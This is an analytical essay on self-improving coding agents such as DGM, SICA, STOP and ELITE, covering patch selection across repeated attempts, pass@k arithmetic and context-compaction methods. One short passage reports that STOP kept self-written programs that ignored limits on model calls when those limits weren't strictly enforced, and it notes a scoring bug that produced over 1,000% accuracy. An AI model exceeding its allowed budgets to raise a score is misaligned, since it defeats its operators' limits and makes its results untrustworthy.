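A language model's answers vary from run to run, so an agent that fails a task may solve it on the next try. Making several attempts can therefore help, but the agent must choose one patch to submit without seeing the hidden tests. Both DGM lineages ended up with a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them.

### How DGM chooses a patch

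The last two steps of the SWE-bench lineage turned the patch check's retry loop into a small competition. The final agent works as follows:

1. It looks up the project's regression tests.
2. It attempts the task. If the patch passes the patch check, the agent runs the regression tests and stores the patch with its test report and score.
3. It resets the repository and tries again, for three attempts in total.
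4. It selects the patch with the best test score. If several patches share that score, a language model reads the task, the tied patches and their test reports, and picks one.
5. It resets the repository once more and applies the selected patch.

An invalid patch counts as an attempt, so there may be fewer than three candidates. The original retry loop stopped at the first valid patch, but this one always makes all three attempts, which is reasonable because regression tests can't show whether the bug is gone. The agent tests the selected patch again at the end but only logs the result. A task with three valid patches takes three attempts and four test runs, plus a judgement if there is a tie.

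Ties are probably common. Most patches leave existing behaviour intact, so they get the same score on regression tests whether or not they fix the bug. The model then chooses among the tied patches.

The agent reached this design in two stages. In step 5 of the lineage, the model chose among all valid patches and could pick one that had failed more tests than another. In step 6, the agent chose the patch with the best test score and used the model only to break ties.

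Step 6 also changed the prompt for later attempts. In step 5, the prompt for a second attempt included a statement that earlier attempts "did not produce enough valid solutions" and an instruction to try a different approach. The statement appeared even if the first patch was valid, and the prompt left out that patch, so the model had no information about which approach to avoid. Since step 6, the prompt has included every earlier valid patch with its score and test report, and an instruction to fix the limitations of those patches or explore a different approach.

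Even when the first patch is already correct, this prompt requires the model to produce something new. The choice may then be between the correct patch and two wrong ones that differ from it only because the prompt asked for a change.

### What happens when every attempt fails

The Polyglot agent also makes up to three attempts, but it normally stops as soon as its tests pass, and no model judges the patches. If no attempt passes all its tests, the agent submits the last one, even if an earlier one passed more tests. The agent's code has a `best_attempt` variable, but it can only hold an attempt whose test run succeeded.

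The rule has some justification, because the three attempts may have run different tests, and the last attempt could also draw on two earlier test reports. It would have been better to save the tests before each reset and run the same set on all three patches.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

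1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.4 of being correct, the chance that at least one of k = 3 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The average of this chance over the tasks in a benchmark is called pass@k. An agent that has to choose one patch per task can reach pass@k only if it always recognises a correct patch. The table shows what the agent has to choose from.

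| Correct patches among the three | Probability | Chance that a random choice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | 0 |
| One | 0.432 | 1/3 |
| Two | 0.288 | 2/3 |
| Three | 0.064 | 1 |

A random choice among the three patches succeeds with probability 0.432 × 1/3 + 0.288 × 2/3 + 0.064 = 0.4, the same as a single attempt. The two extra attempts help only if the agent can tell good patches from bad ones.

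A selector that picks a correct patch 80% of the time when there is one solves 0.8 × 0.784 = 63% of tasks. That is a large improvement on 40%, but 80% is a demanding standard. A random choice picks a correct patch in 51% of the cases that have one (0.4 / 0.784), partly because sometimes all three are correct.

DGM's own results are still pass@1 scores, since the agent makes its attempts before it submits a single patch.

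### Attempts that fail together

Real attempts are not independent in this sense, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.8 per attempt and can't solve the other half. Its average success rate per attempt is still 0.4, but the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.496, and more attempts can't raise it above 0.5.

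Benchmark results look more like this second case. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano attempt every task in SWE-bench Verified eight times. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks. If every task had that same chance, eight attempts would include a correct patch for 99.99% of them. The actual figure was 79.0%. Sixteen attempts raised it to only 79.2%, which is one more task out of 500. (Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows the same pattern: in *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an agent solved 52 of 89 tasks in all five runs and 16 in none.)

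The model may be unable to solve the remaining tasks, or it may solve them so rarely that sixteen attempts weren't enough. Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out that a finite number of attempts can't distinguish these two cases.

Feedback from earlier attempts changes the calculation again. The general formula for three attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed, and p₃ is the chance that the third succeeds after two failures. Without feedback, these chances usually fall, since a failure suggests that the task is hard. In the example with the impossible tasks, p₁ is 0.4 but p₂ is only 0.13. A useful error report can raise them. If it lifted both to 0.5, the total would be 0.85. But if the earlier patch leads the model to repeat the same wrong idea, feedback makes the later attempts less useful.

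The test reports probably help DGM's SWE-bench agent only a little, since they cover only regression tests. The earlier patches may help more, because they show the model what it has already tried.

### Earlier systems that chose the best of several

Two years before DGM, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) started with a program that already made several attempts. This "seed improver" prompts a language model for several improved versions of a solution, scores each with a utility function and returns the best. STOP then runs the seed improver on its own source code and rates each new improver by how well it improves solutions to a set of other problems.

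Choosing the best of several candidates was therefore not something the system discovered. What GPT-4 added were strategies for deciding what to try next:

- Beam search, the most common, keeps the best few solutions and develops each of them further.
- Genetic algorithms change solutions at random and combine parts of different ones.
- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, but does so less and less often as the search goes on.
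- Bandit methods decide which candidates deserve more testing when the scores are noisy.

All of these were well-known algorithms, but using them to organise calls to a language model was newer. Zelikman and colleagues note that the beam search resembles Tree of Thoughts, a method published well after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 couldn't have copied the method from that paper, though its training data surely covered beam search.

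Many of the proposed genetic algorithms changed random characters in the code, which has almost no chance of producing a working program. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the improvers got worse on average, and only 12% of runs achieved a gain of at least 3%.

One GPT-4 improver that the system developed on a single type of problem also worked on five others. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, it raised the score from the seed's 21.2% to 75.1%.

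Choosing among attempts is much easier in STOP than in DGM, because STOP's improver can call the utility function and so measure what it is supposed to maximise. A DGM agent can't run the hidden tests, so it has to rely on regression tests and a model's evaluation. STOP's scores can still be wrong. One of its scoring functions reported an accuracy of over 1,000% because a program had returned its answers in an array of an unexpected shape, and a system that always keeps the highest-scoring program would keep that one.

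Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe a closer precedent for DGM's procedure. Agentless is a fixed pipeline in which GPT-4o doesn't choose its own actions. It makes four separate guesses about which code to edit and writes ten patches for each, so every task gets 40 candidates. The pipeline then narrows them down:

1. It keeps the patches that fail the fewest regression tests.
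2. Of those, it keeps the ones that pass a reproduction test, which the model wrote to show the reported bug. If none pass, it ignores this test.
3. It submits the most frequent patch among those left, treating patches as equal if they differ only in details such as spacing and comments.

Xia and colleagues measured what each filter contributed on 300 SWE-bench tasks.

| Selection method | Tasks solved | Cost of selection per task |
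|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 77 (25.7%) | $0.00 |
| With regression tests | 81 (27.0%) | $0.01 |
| With regression and reproduction tests | 96 (32.0%) | $0.25 |
| Perfect selection | 126 (42.0%) | – |

Regression tests, the only tests in DGM's SWE-bench procedure, raised the number of solved tasks by four. This fits the idea that they rarely distinguish a correct patch from a wrong one. Reproduction tests added another 15 solved tasks, although many of the tests were faulty. The model produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 tasks, but only 94 of these tests passed with the reference fix applied.

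DGM's tie-breaker has precedents too. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes MASAI, a human-designed system in which a model ranks patches using the task description and any available test results, the same information DGM's tie-breaker gets. Another entry, Codev, checks each patch with tests from other attempts as well as the tests written alongside it. Several entries use majority votes, and one groups similar patches and submits the most typical one from the largest group.

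### How well agents pick the right patch

Methods based on agreement can choose the wrong patch when several attempts arrive at the same plausible but wrong fix, which *EGSS* (2026) calls a consensus error. DGM doesn't take votes, and agreement among its attempts would mean less because it prompts later attempts to try something different.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compared several methods for choosing a patch, using sets of 16 patches per task from two open models. The methods included rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an agent writes after looking at the repository.

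| Selector | Tasks solved with patches from Qwen3-32B | Tasks solved with patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Model that classifies patches | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |

Here generated tests were barely better than agreement, while in Agentless they were the most valuable filter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that ranking patches with tests clearly outperformed majority voting. It first ranked the patches by the existing tests, then ran a selected subset of the 40 reproduction tests it had written for each task. The quality of the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) should make test quality easier to measure because it provides 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, and about a third of the patches are correct. A good test should accept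 all the correct patches for a task and reject the rest.

A selector can also rate each patch separately or compare patches with each other. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), separate ratings take less computation but need a consistent scale, while comparisons only need a judgement about which patch is better. Comparing every pair takes much more computation as the number of patches grows, because three patches make three pairs but eight make 28.

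Sunkaraneni and colleagues used both methods. In their system, a model first rejects patches that look wrong, then compares the remaining ones in pairs, and the system submits the patch with the most wins. This raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 67.0% to 76.4%. A perfect selector would have reached 79.0%, because 105 of the 118 tasks the system still failed had no correct patch among the eight patches generated.

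Their experiment with school maths problems shows why comparing answers helps. When each answer was rated separately, the share of problems with a tie for the top rating rose from 56% with two answers to 93% with eight. Pairwise comparison still captured 77% to 80% of the possible gain. DGM's tie-breaker also compares patches, though it reads all the tied ones together rather than in pairs.

In theory, taking a majority of repeated votes can make even a poor judge reliable. If a judge picks the better of two patches 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 15 votes 79%. But a model that misunderstands the bug report may well do so in every vote. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, three votes per pair instead of one raised the score only from 75.5% to 76.2%, and further votes added little.

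Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that selecting by a model's preferences gave worse results than no selection in some cases, and that a simple rule did better than the model in others. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often DGM's tie-breaker picked correctly, so its contribution is unknown.

### The compute objection

Three attempts take roughly three times as much computation as one. A sceptic could therefore argue that DGM's higher score came from the extra computation, not from a better tool.

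DGM's evaluation method gives this some support. DGM selects agents without considering what they cost to run, whereas SICA's utility formula includes that cost, which may be why SICA never added repeated attempts. SICA's starting agent averaged $1.91 and 130 seconds per problem. Three such attempts in a row would take 390 seconds, and SICA cancels everything after 300. Running them in parallel would solve the time problem, but the extra $3.82 would lower the utility by about 0.096, and the agent would have to solve 19 percentage points more of its problems to make up for that.

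STOP is a clearer example of a system that raised its score by making more model calls. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on those calls, the system kept programs that ignored the limits because they performed better.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DGM's better agents tend to cost more to run, but some expensive agents do worse than cheaper ones. Their main comparison gives the starting agent one attempt per task and the final SWE-bench agent three, so it doesn't show what the starting agent could have done with the same budget, for example in a single, longer attempt. *SWE-Master* tested longer attempts with its own agent, which reached 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified as the turn limit rose from 25 to 150.

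The best reply to the objection is that extra attempts alone achieve nothing. As the arithmetic above shows, an agent that picks one of three patches at random does no better than an agent that tries once. The gain comes from selection, and two experiments isolate it by comparing selectors on patches from the same model:

- *SWE-World* (2026) ranked eight attempts per task with three different verifiers, models that judge whether a patch is correct. A single attempt solved 55.0% of tasks. Two of the verifiers raised this to 59.4% and 59.6%, while the third, which predicts a test report before giving its verdict, raised it to 68.2%.
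- Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a fixed set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B and gave the judge access to the repository. The score rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, although the judge was choosing from exactly the same patches.

Choosing among attempts is therefore a capability in its own right. It also takes time, since access to the repository made each judgement much slower. In DGM, much of the credit for this capability belongs to the people who wrote the judge and the test routines.

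Zhang and colleagues also argue that better models can't take over certain parts of a harness, including parallel workflows. That is doubtful for DGM's version, because a model with a shell can save its patch, reset the repository with Git and start again. But the model can't easily clear its first attempt from its context. A harness can start a new conversation without the earlier reasoning, so the second attempt is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

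Whether repeated attempts are worth the money depends on the alternatives. With eight attempts and three votes per pair, GPT-5.4 nano solved 76.2% of tasks for $1.10 each. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% for $1.05, so switching to a stronger model would have given about the same score for about the same money, though Sunkaraneni and colleagues caution that the two figures come from different set-ups. The gains from repeated attempts can also be much smaller. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes making three attempts, the same number as DGM, and choosing among them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. This raised the score by 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro.

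## Fitting the work into a limited context

An agent that makes several attempts at a task starts a new conversation for each one, but a single attempt can still outgrow the model's context window. At every step, the harness sends the model the whole history, including every file viewed and every test report. Tool output makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn, according to *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025).

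### Why long histories are a problem

If the history is longer than the context window, the provider rejects the request, and the run ends unless the harness can shorten the text. Histories rarely get that long on SWE-bench. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple agent that keeps its full history. The median history on SWE-bench Verified was 32,000 tokens long, and the longest reached the model's limit of 200,000.

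Longer jobs routinely fill the context window. In *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2.7 had up to 200 steps to speed up programs for graphics processors. When the harness kept the full history, 98% of the runs filled the 256,000-token window and ended early, at a median of 99 steps. The programs ended up 1.30 times as fast as the baseline on average, compared with 2.23 times when the harness shortened the history along the way.

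Cost becomes a problem long before the context window is full, because the model rereads all earlier steps at each new one. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens after 50 steps and 10.1 million after 100, so doubling the steps makes the run cost about four times as much. Providers reduce this cost by caching their computation for the unchanged beginning of a text. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, new input tokens cost five to six times as much as cached ones. But any change near the start of the history invalidates the cache for everything after it.

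Models also make worse use of long inputs than short ones, a problem known as context rot. For example, they often overlook information in the middle of a long text. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that a model's useful context limit can therefore be much smaller than its official one.

### DGM's summariser

Step 4 of DGM's SWE-bench lineage deals only with the overflow itself. The code that Zhang and colleagues print works as follows:

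1. When a request fails, it checks whether the error message contains "Input is too long for requested model" or "maximum context length".
2. It sets aside the last two messages, normally the model's latest tool call and the result.
3. It has the model write a concise summary of the older messages.
4. It builds a new history from the text of the first message, the summary and the last two messages, then tries again.

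If the summary fails, the code deletes everything between the first message and the last two. Keeping the last two makes sense because a tool result means little without the call that produced it.

The summariser keeps tool results unchanged only in the last two messages, although a comment in the code reads "keeps tool results as is for accuracy". The code passes only `text` blocks from older messages to the summariser. Claude's message format puts tool calls and tool results in other types of block, so the summariser receives neither from those messages.

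Suppose an agent is fixing a date parser and the history overflows after the seventh message.

| Message | Content | What the summariser receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task: `parse_date` crashes on an empty string | The task |
| 2 | "I'll look at the parser", and a call to view `dates.py` | "I'll look at the parser" |
| 3 | 50 lines of `dates.py` | Nothing |
| 4 | "Now I'll run the tests", and the command | "Now I'll run the tests" |
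| 5 | Two failures, `test_empty` and `test_leap_year` | Nothing |
| 6 | "I'll check the form", and a call to view `forms.py` | Nothing, because the code keeps this message |
| 7 | 40 lines of `forms.py` | Nothing, because the code keeps this message |

The summary can state that the agent looked at the parser and ran the tests, but not what the parser contains or which tests failed. A better summariser wouldn't help, because the missing facts aren't in its input. They survive only if the model happened to repeat them in its own words, for example by writing "`test_leap_year` fails too" in message 6, and even that wouldn't reach the summary until a later overflow. The agent can view `dates.py` again and rerun the tests, but it has to realise that it needs to. (If a harness passes tool results to the model as ordinary text, they do reach the summariser, which condenses them instead of keeping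 them as they are.)

The printed code also doesn't save the shortened history. The function that handles the error returns only the model's response, so the rest of the program still has the full history. The program then adds the response and the next tool result, sends everything again and gets another error. After the first overflow, every step takes a rejected request, a new summary and a second request, and the model never sees more than one tool result at a time. If it views `dates.py` and then `forms.py`, the first file is gone before the model can compare the two.

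Tirmazi and colleagues explain why deployed agents don't summarise the full history afresh each time. With Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13, and writing the summary takes about 26 minutes. DGM's concise summaries would cost far less, but the agent pays for one at every step. One accidental benefit of the flaw is that DGM always summarises the original messages. An agent that saves its summaries has to summarise them too later on, and can lose more detail each time.

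If the last tool result is long enough to fill the context window by itself, shortening the older messages can't help, and the code doesn't limit how many times it tries.

The agent wrote no tests for this step. A test with one tool result among the older messages would have revealed the problem with the filter. The effect on DGM's score was probably small, because few SWE-bench runs should get this long if they resemble those that Belcak and colleagues measured.

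### How SICA keeps text out of the history

SICA relies on keeping its context from filling up. Its starting agent already had one of the most effective methods for this, sub-agents that return only their answers. In the self-improvement run that Robeyns and colleagues include in their paper, the sub-agent that wrote the new feature processed 1.39 million tokens, while the main agent processed about 106,000.

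A sub-agent's answer is also a kind of summary and can leave out something important. But the sub-agent is given the caller's request before it starts, while DGM's summariser has to select details before it is clear which ones the agent will need later.

The starting agent also handles open files in a way that makes better use of the cache. Their contents appear near the top of the prompt, so updating them there after every edit would make the provider process everything below them again. SICA instead adds each edit to the end of the prompt as a diff and merges the diffs into the file view only after several have accumulated.

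SICA then made three updates to itself that were meant to shorten the text further. Updates 8 and 13 trim the unchanged lines around each edit. In update 13, the number of lines shown depends on the syntax tree in Python files and on text patterns in other files. Update 11 sets a file-size threshold of 100 KB, roughly 25,000 tokens at four characters per token, but Robeyns and colleagues don't explain what happens to files above it.

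The averages over all benchmark problems show no saving in tokens.

| Update | Tokens per problem, previous version | Tokens per problem, this version | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, Minimal Diff Output | 0.23 million | 0.26 million | $2.15 to $2.03 |
| 11, File Size Optimization | 0.22 million | 0.27 million | $1.77 to $2.25 |
| 13, Context-Sensitive Diffs | 0.26 million | 0.29 million | $1.58 to $1.66 |

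Token use rose after each update, but these figures are as noisy as SICA's scores, so the updates may still have reduced it slightly. Over the whole run, tokens per problem rose from 0.24 to 0.30 million while the cost fell by 11%. The cached share of tokens rose from 32.5% to 36.3%, which may explain part of the fall in cost.

### Summaries and long-term memory

A summary of this kind lasts for one conversation and is gone when DGM's agent starts its next attempt or task. Long-term memory stores information from one task, such as a note that a project's tests need a certain setting, so that the agent can use it in another.

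Zhou and colleagues similarly separate the two, noting that an agent may use a failed test to repair a patch and still carry nothing over to the next task. A successful patch, they add, can leave behind a memory that is too general. Mistakes in long-term memory can affect later tasks, so they are more serious than mistakes in a summary, which can spoil only the current task.

SICA has a simple long-term memory of its work on itself. After adding a feature, the agent describes it in a change log, and the archive keeps the results of earlier versions. DGM's summariser doesn't add a comparable memory, and the effect of long-term memory on scores would need to be tested separately from the effect of summaries.

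### Summarising or deleting

The simplest alternative to a summary is to delete old tool output. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Their deletion method, observation masking, replaces all tool output older than the last ten turns with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. Their summary method condenses 21 turns at a time and also leaves the last ten intact.

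| Model | Full history | Old output deleted | Older turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

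(Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.)

Deletion was the cheapest method in four of the five set-ups, and agents solved about as many tasks with it as with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but the last row shows statistically significant drops for both, including one of nine percentage points with summaries.

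Summaries cost more partly because the model has to write them, which accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost. They also made runs longer, with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaging 52 turns with summaries and 44 with deletion. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

Combining the two methods, by deleting old output first and summarising only very long histories, cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summaries alone on 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder. The settings may need tuning for each agent. In OpenHands, another coding agent, a ten-turn window hurt performance badly, and deletion matched summaries only after the researchers tuned the window.

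Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Their own method, CliffCompaction, compacts the history only when it reaches the limit. It drops tool results longer than 500 characters, cuts the model's thoughts to 300 characters and reduces tool calls to short signatures. The signatures show which file the agent viewed, so it can open the file again. The most recent turns stay intact. At the next compaction, the method discards what remains from the previous one.

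| Method | Kimi K2.7 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest turns as new ones arrive | 72.8%, $0.26 | 72.9%, $0.16 |
| Summary | 70.3%, $0.18 | 70.3%, $0.12 |
| Clear old tool output, then summarise if necessary | 71.0%, $0.20 | 72.7%, $0.12 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3%, $0.19 | 72.6%, $0.12 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the methods' scores differ by at most 2.6 percentage points. Dropping the oldest turns scored best but cost more than keeping the full history ($0.24 versus $0.15), because each removal changes the start of the prompt and invalidates the cache. Observation masking probably avoids much of this cost, since it changes the prompt only about ten turns from the end.

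The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Again limited to 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 55.5% with summaries. It solved 59.2% with its full history.

Strong models can manage with summaries alone. Belcak and colleagues tested several context limits on six benchmarks of long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 percentage points lower and 5.6 points higher than it did with the full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored between 3.3 points lower and 4.4 points higher.

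They also tried an extreme version in which the model starts a new conversation after every action, with only the task and its own notes. Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified this way and 70.0% with the full history, while GPT 5.6 Sol solved 82.4% and 84.4%. DGM's agent works under similar conditions after an overflow. But Belcak's models updated their notes after seeing each tool result, so they could record what it showed. Withholding tool results from the summariser is therefore a bigger problem for DGM than keeping only two messages.

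### What a coding agent can afford to forget

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They chose tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway and had one of 12 models compress the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary. It finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5.

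The test is stricter than normal use. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, which left little room to view a file again. The coding histories were also short, averaging 2,300 to 5,500 tokens depending on where the run stopped, so a summary had only a few hundred tokens.

Even so, performance fell much less on coding than on web research. For the coding tasks, Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue with only the task and the partly edited repository, without the history or a summary.

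| Share of the run completed | Repository only | Repository and summary |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's edits stay in the repository after its history is deleted, which helps explain why simple deletion works so well. The summaries didn't help early in a run, but later they added about 14 percentage points, probably because by then the agent had made decisions and ruled out ideas that the code doesn't show. In web research, where most findings exist only in the history, success fell from 52.9% at the first stopping point to 34.6% at the last.

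When a summary left out progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps, and when a summary presented a guess as a fact, the agent was more likely to stop too early. Deleting context instead of summarizing it can also cause repeated work, but it doesn't rewrite guesses as facts.

A summary can in theory hold more than a selection of old messages in the same space, and Tirmazi and colleagues prove this for certain kinds of question. In practice, models are poor at preserving exact details. When the researchers ran a list of 15,000 items through Anthropic's compaction service and asked whether particular items had been on it, the answers were little better than guesses. Belcak and colleagues suggest saving the full record outside the context and giving the agent a tool to search it. Neither DGM's winning lineage nor SICA's list of updates includes such a tool.

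### What coding products do

Most coding products summarise their history. Tirmazi and colleagues examined Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor. All six continue from a shortened history and build each later summary on the last one. They typically summarise when the history passes a threshold, such as 95% of the window, so unlike DGM they don't depend on the wording of a provider's error messages, which can change.

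Claude Code combines both methods. In the reimplementation by Nguyen and colleagues, it first clears all but the five most recent tool results and writes a summary only if that doesn't free enough space. This may not be the best arrangement. When they ran GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model solved 71.0% of tasks with Claude Code's own compaction and 76.7% with CliffCompaction at a similar context length.

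Newer research trains models to manage their own context. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent learns to write its own summaries near the context limit while keeping the most recent turns word for word. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the model also chooses when to summarize, ideally after it has finished a stage of the work and no longer needs the details. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to summarize, it solved fewer tasks.

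## How the starting tools decide what gets added

The simplest explanation for why the agents added the same kinds of tools is that agents add whatever their starting tools lack. SICA and DGM fit this explanation well, since both started with a coarse file editor and improved it.

But the explanation is nearly true by definition, since an invention is something earlier versions lacked. A starting agent also lacks many things that it never adds. To be testable, the explanation has to predict which gap an agent will fill. For example, agents that start with the same poor editor should improve it whatever model they use, and agents that start with a good editor should add something else. If the gap is in the harness, filling it should also help other models and other kinds of task.

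### Finding gaps by reading the code

ELITE, the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, comes close to a direct test because the agent has to find gaps without any task results. Ren and colleagues started it from a harness like DGM's, with a shell and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. In each of ten rounds, a model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then names seven limitations. Seven copies of the agent each get a fix for one limitation. The agent then compares the patches, picks a few that work together and rewrites them as a single new version. Scripts check that this version still runs and can call its tools.

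Ren and colleagues print code from one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one with Qwen-3.7-Plus.

| Model | Round | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 | The harness misses tool calls in a slightly wrong format | A parser that accepts more formats |
| DeepSeek | 6 | The shell tool returns no exit code and hangs on long output | Exit codes and continuous reading of output |
| DeepSeek | 9 | The agent submits its patch without a separate review | One review of the finished patch |
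| Qwen | 5 | Finding the project's tests takes a call to the model | A file scan that builds the test command |
| Qwen | 8 | Replacements fail over trailing spaces, and the editor doesn't check syntax | Tolerance for trailing spaces, and syntax checks for Python and JSON |
| Qwen | 9 | The agent can't tell which tests a change affects | A search for tests that refer to the changed modules |

The Qwen run supports the explanation best. The starting editor couldn't replace an exact piece of text, but the agent's editor could do so before round 8, so an earlier round must have added string replacement. DGM had made the same addition with an older model and with access to its failures. Qwen's agent then added the syntax check that both of DGM's winning lineages lacked. This check is weaker than SWE-agent's linter because it reports an error but leaves the broken code in the file.

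DGM's winning lineages made no comparable changes to the shell. Ren and colleagues tested the changes with one command that fails silently with exit code 7 and another that prints 100,000 lines before failing with the same code. The version before round 6 returned no exit code for the first command and timed out on the second. The new version returned the correct exit code for both commands and all 100,000 lines from the second.

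The patch review also caught a mistake that an instruction had not prevented. The starting prompt already told the agent to check its changes for accidental files, but on a task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent left behind three files from a database server, with 15,710 lines of text. The review removed them and left the source code changes intact.

Ren and colleagues also ran DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a later system of the same kind, from the same starting agent. Both used results from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. The table gives average scores over three runs with DeepSeek, on those 60 tasks and on 50 tasks from each of the other benchmarks.

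| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained 27 to 28 points on Pro, but these gains almost disappeared on the other benchmarks, which suggests that DGM and HGM had not mainly filled general gaps in the harness. ELITE's gains carried over better, probably because its model searched the code for faults without information about the tasks the agent would face. The pattern was weaker with Qwen, where DGM and HGM each gained six points on Verified.

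A variant of ELITE points the same way. It tested the seven versions in each round on 30 Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. It reached 91.7% on Pro but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. (This was a single run.)

The first round that produced a new version is harder to explain. In one DeepSeek run, that version raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and all later rounds together added only five points. When Ren and colleagues tested the seven versions behind it separately, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Six different fixes are unlikely to be worth 17 to 23 points each, so they may all have eased the same bottleneck. The starting agent's 60.0% may also have been unluckily low, in which case the gaps mattered less than the table suggests.

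### Same start, different evidence

HGM differs from DGM in how it chooses a parent. DGM looks at an agent's own score, while HGM adds up the results of the agent and all its descendants. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution whose average is about

(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Suppose agent A solved 5 of 10 tasks but its descendants solved 40 of 50, while agent B solved 7 of 10 and has no descendants. A's average is 46/62, or 0.74, and B's is 8/12, or 0.67. A is therefore more likely to be the next parent, despite its lower score.

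The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps this method and changes what the agent reads before it modifies itself. HGM's agent reads the record of one failed task. MGM's may also read its own records from two tasks, or compare its record with that of an agent from another lineage on the same task. Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same starting agent, the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 modifications, so the starting tools can't explain any difference between the two.

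The starting agent's main file comes from DGM's code, so the agent probably had the same coarse editor. But the lineage that led to MGM's best Polyglot agent left the editor alone. It made three other changes:

1. The first is an instruction to inspect interfaces before coding. The agent must look at stubs (files with function names but no working code), tests and related classes, and then implement exactly the interfaces it finds there.
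2. The second turns this advice into a separate planning phase. The agent writes a `contract_plan` that lists every class, function, argument and error message the solution needs. It then writes the code and checks it against a list of six questions.
3. The third runs the tests after the agent has finished and sends any failures back, for up to five rounds of repairs.

The third change uses `TEST_COMMANDS`, the same inherited table that DGM's Polyglot test runner uses, so people's earlier work also influenced what was easy to add. Unlike DGM, MGM keeps the conversation and the code between rounds, so the model can repair its patch instead of starting again.

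MGM's test loop may depend on a feature that the starting shell lacked. The code treats the exit code as 0 unless the shell tool's output contains the words "exit code". ELITE's starting shell, which also came from DGM's harness, returned no exit codes. If MGM's starting shell didn't either, the agent would treat every test run as a success and never repair anything. The agent's tests for this change cover only the function that counts passes and failures, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

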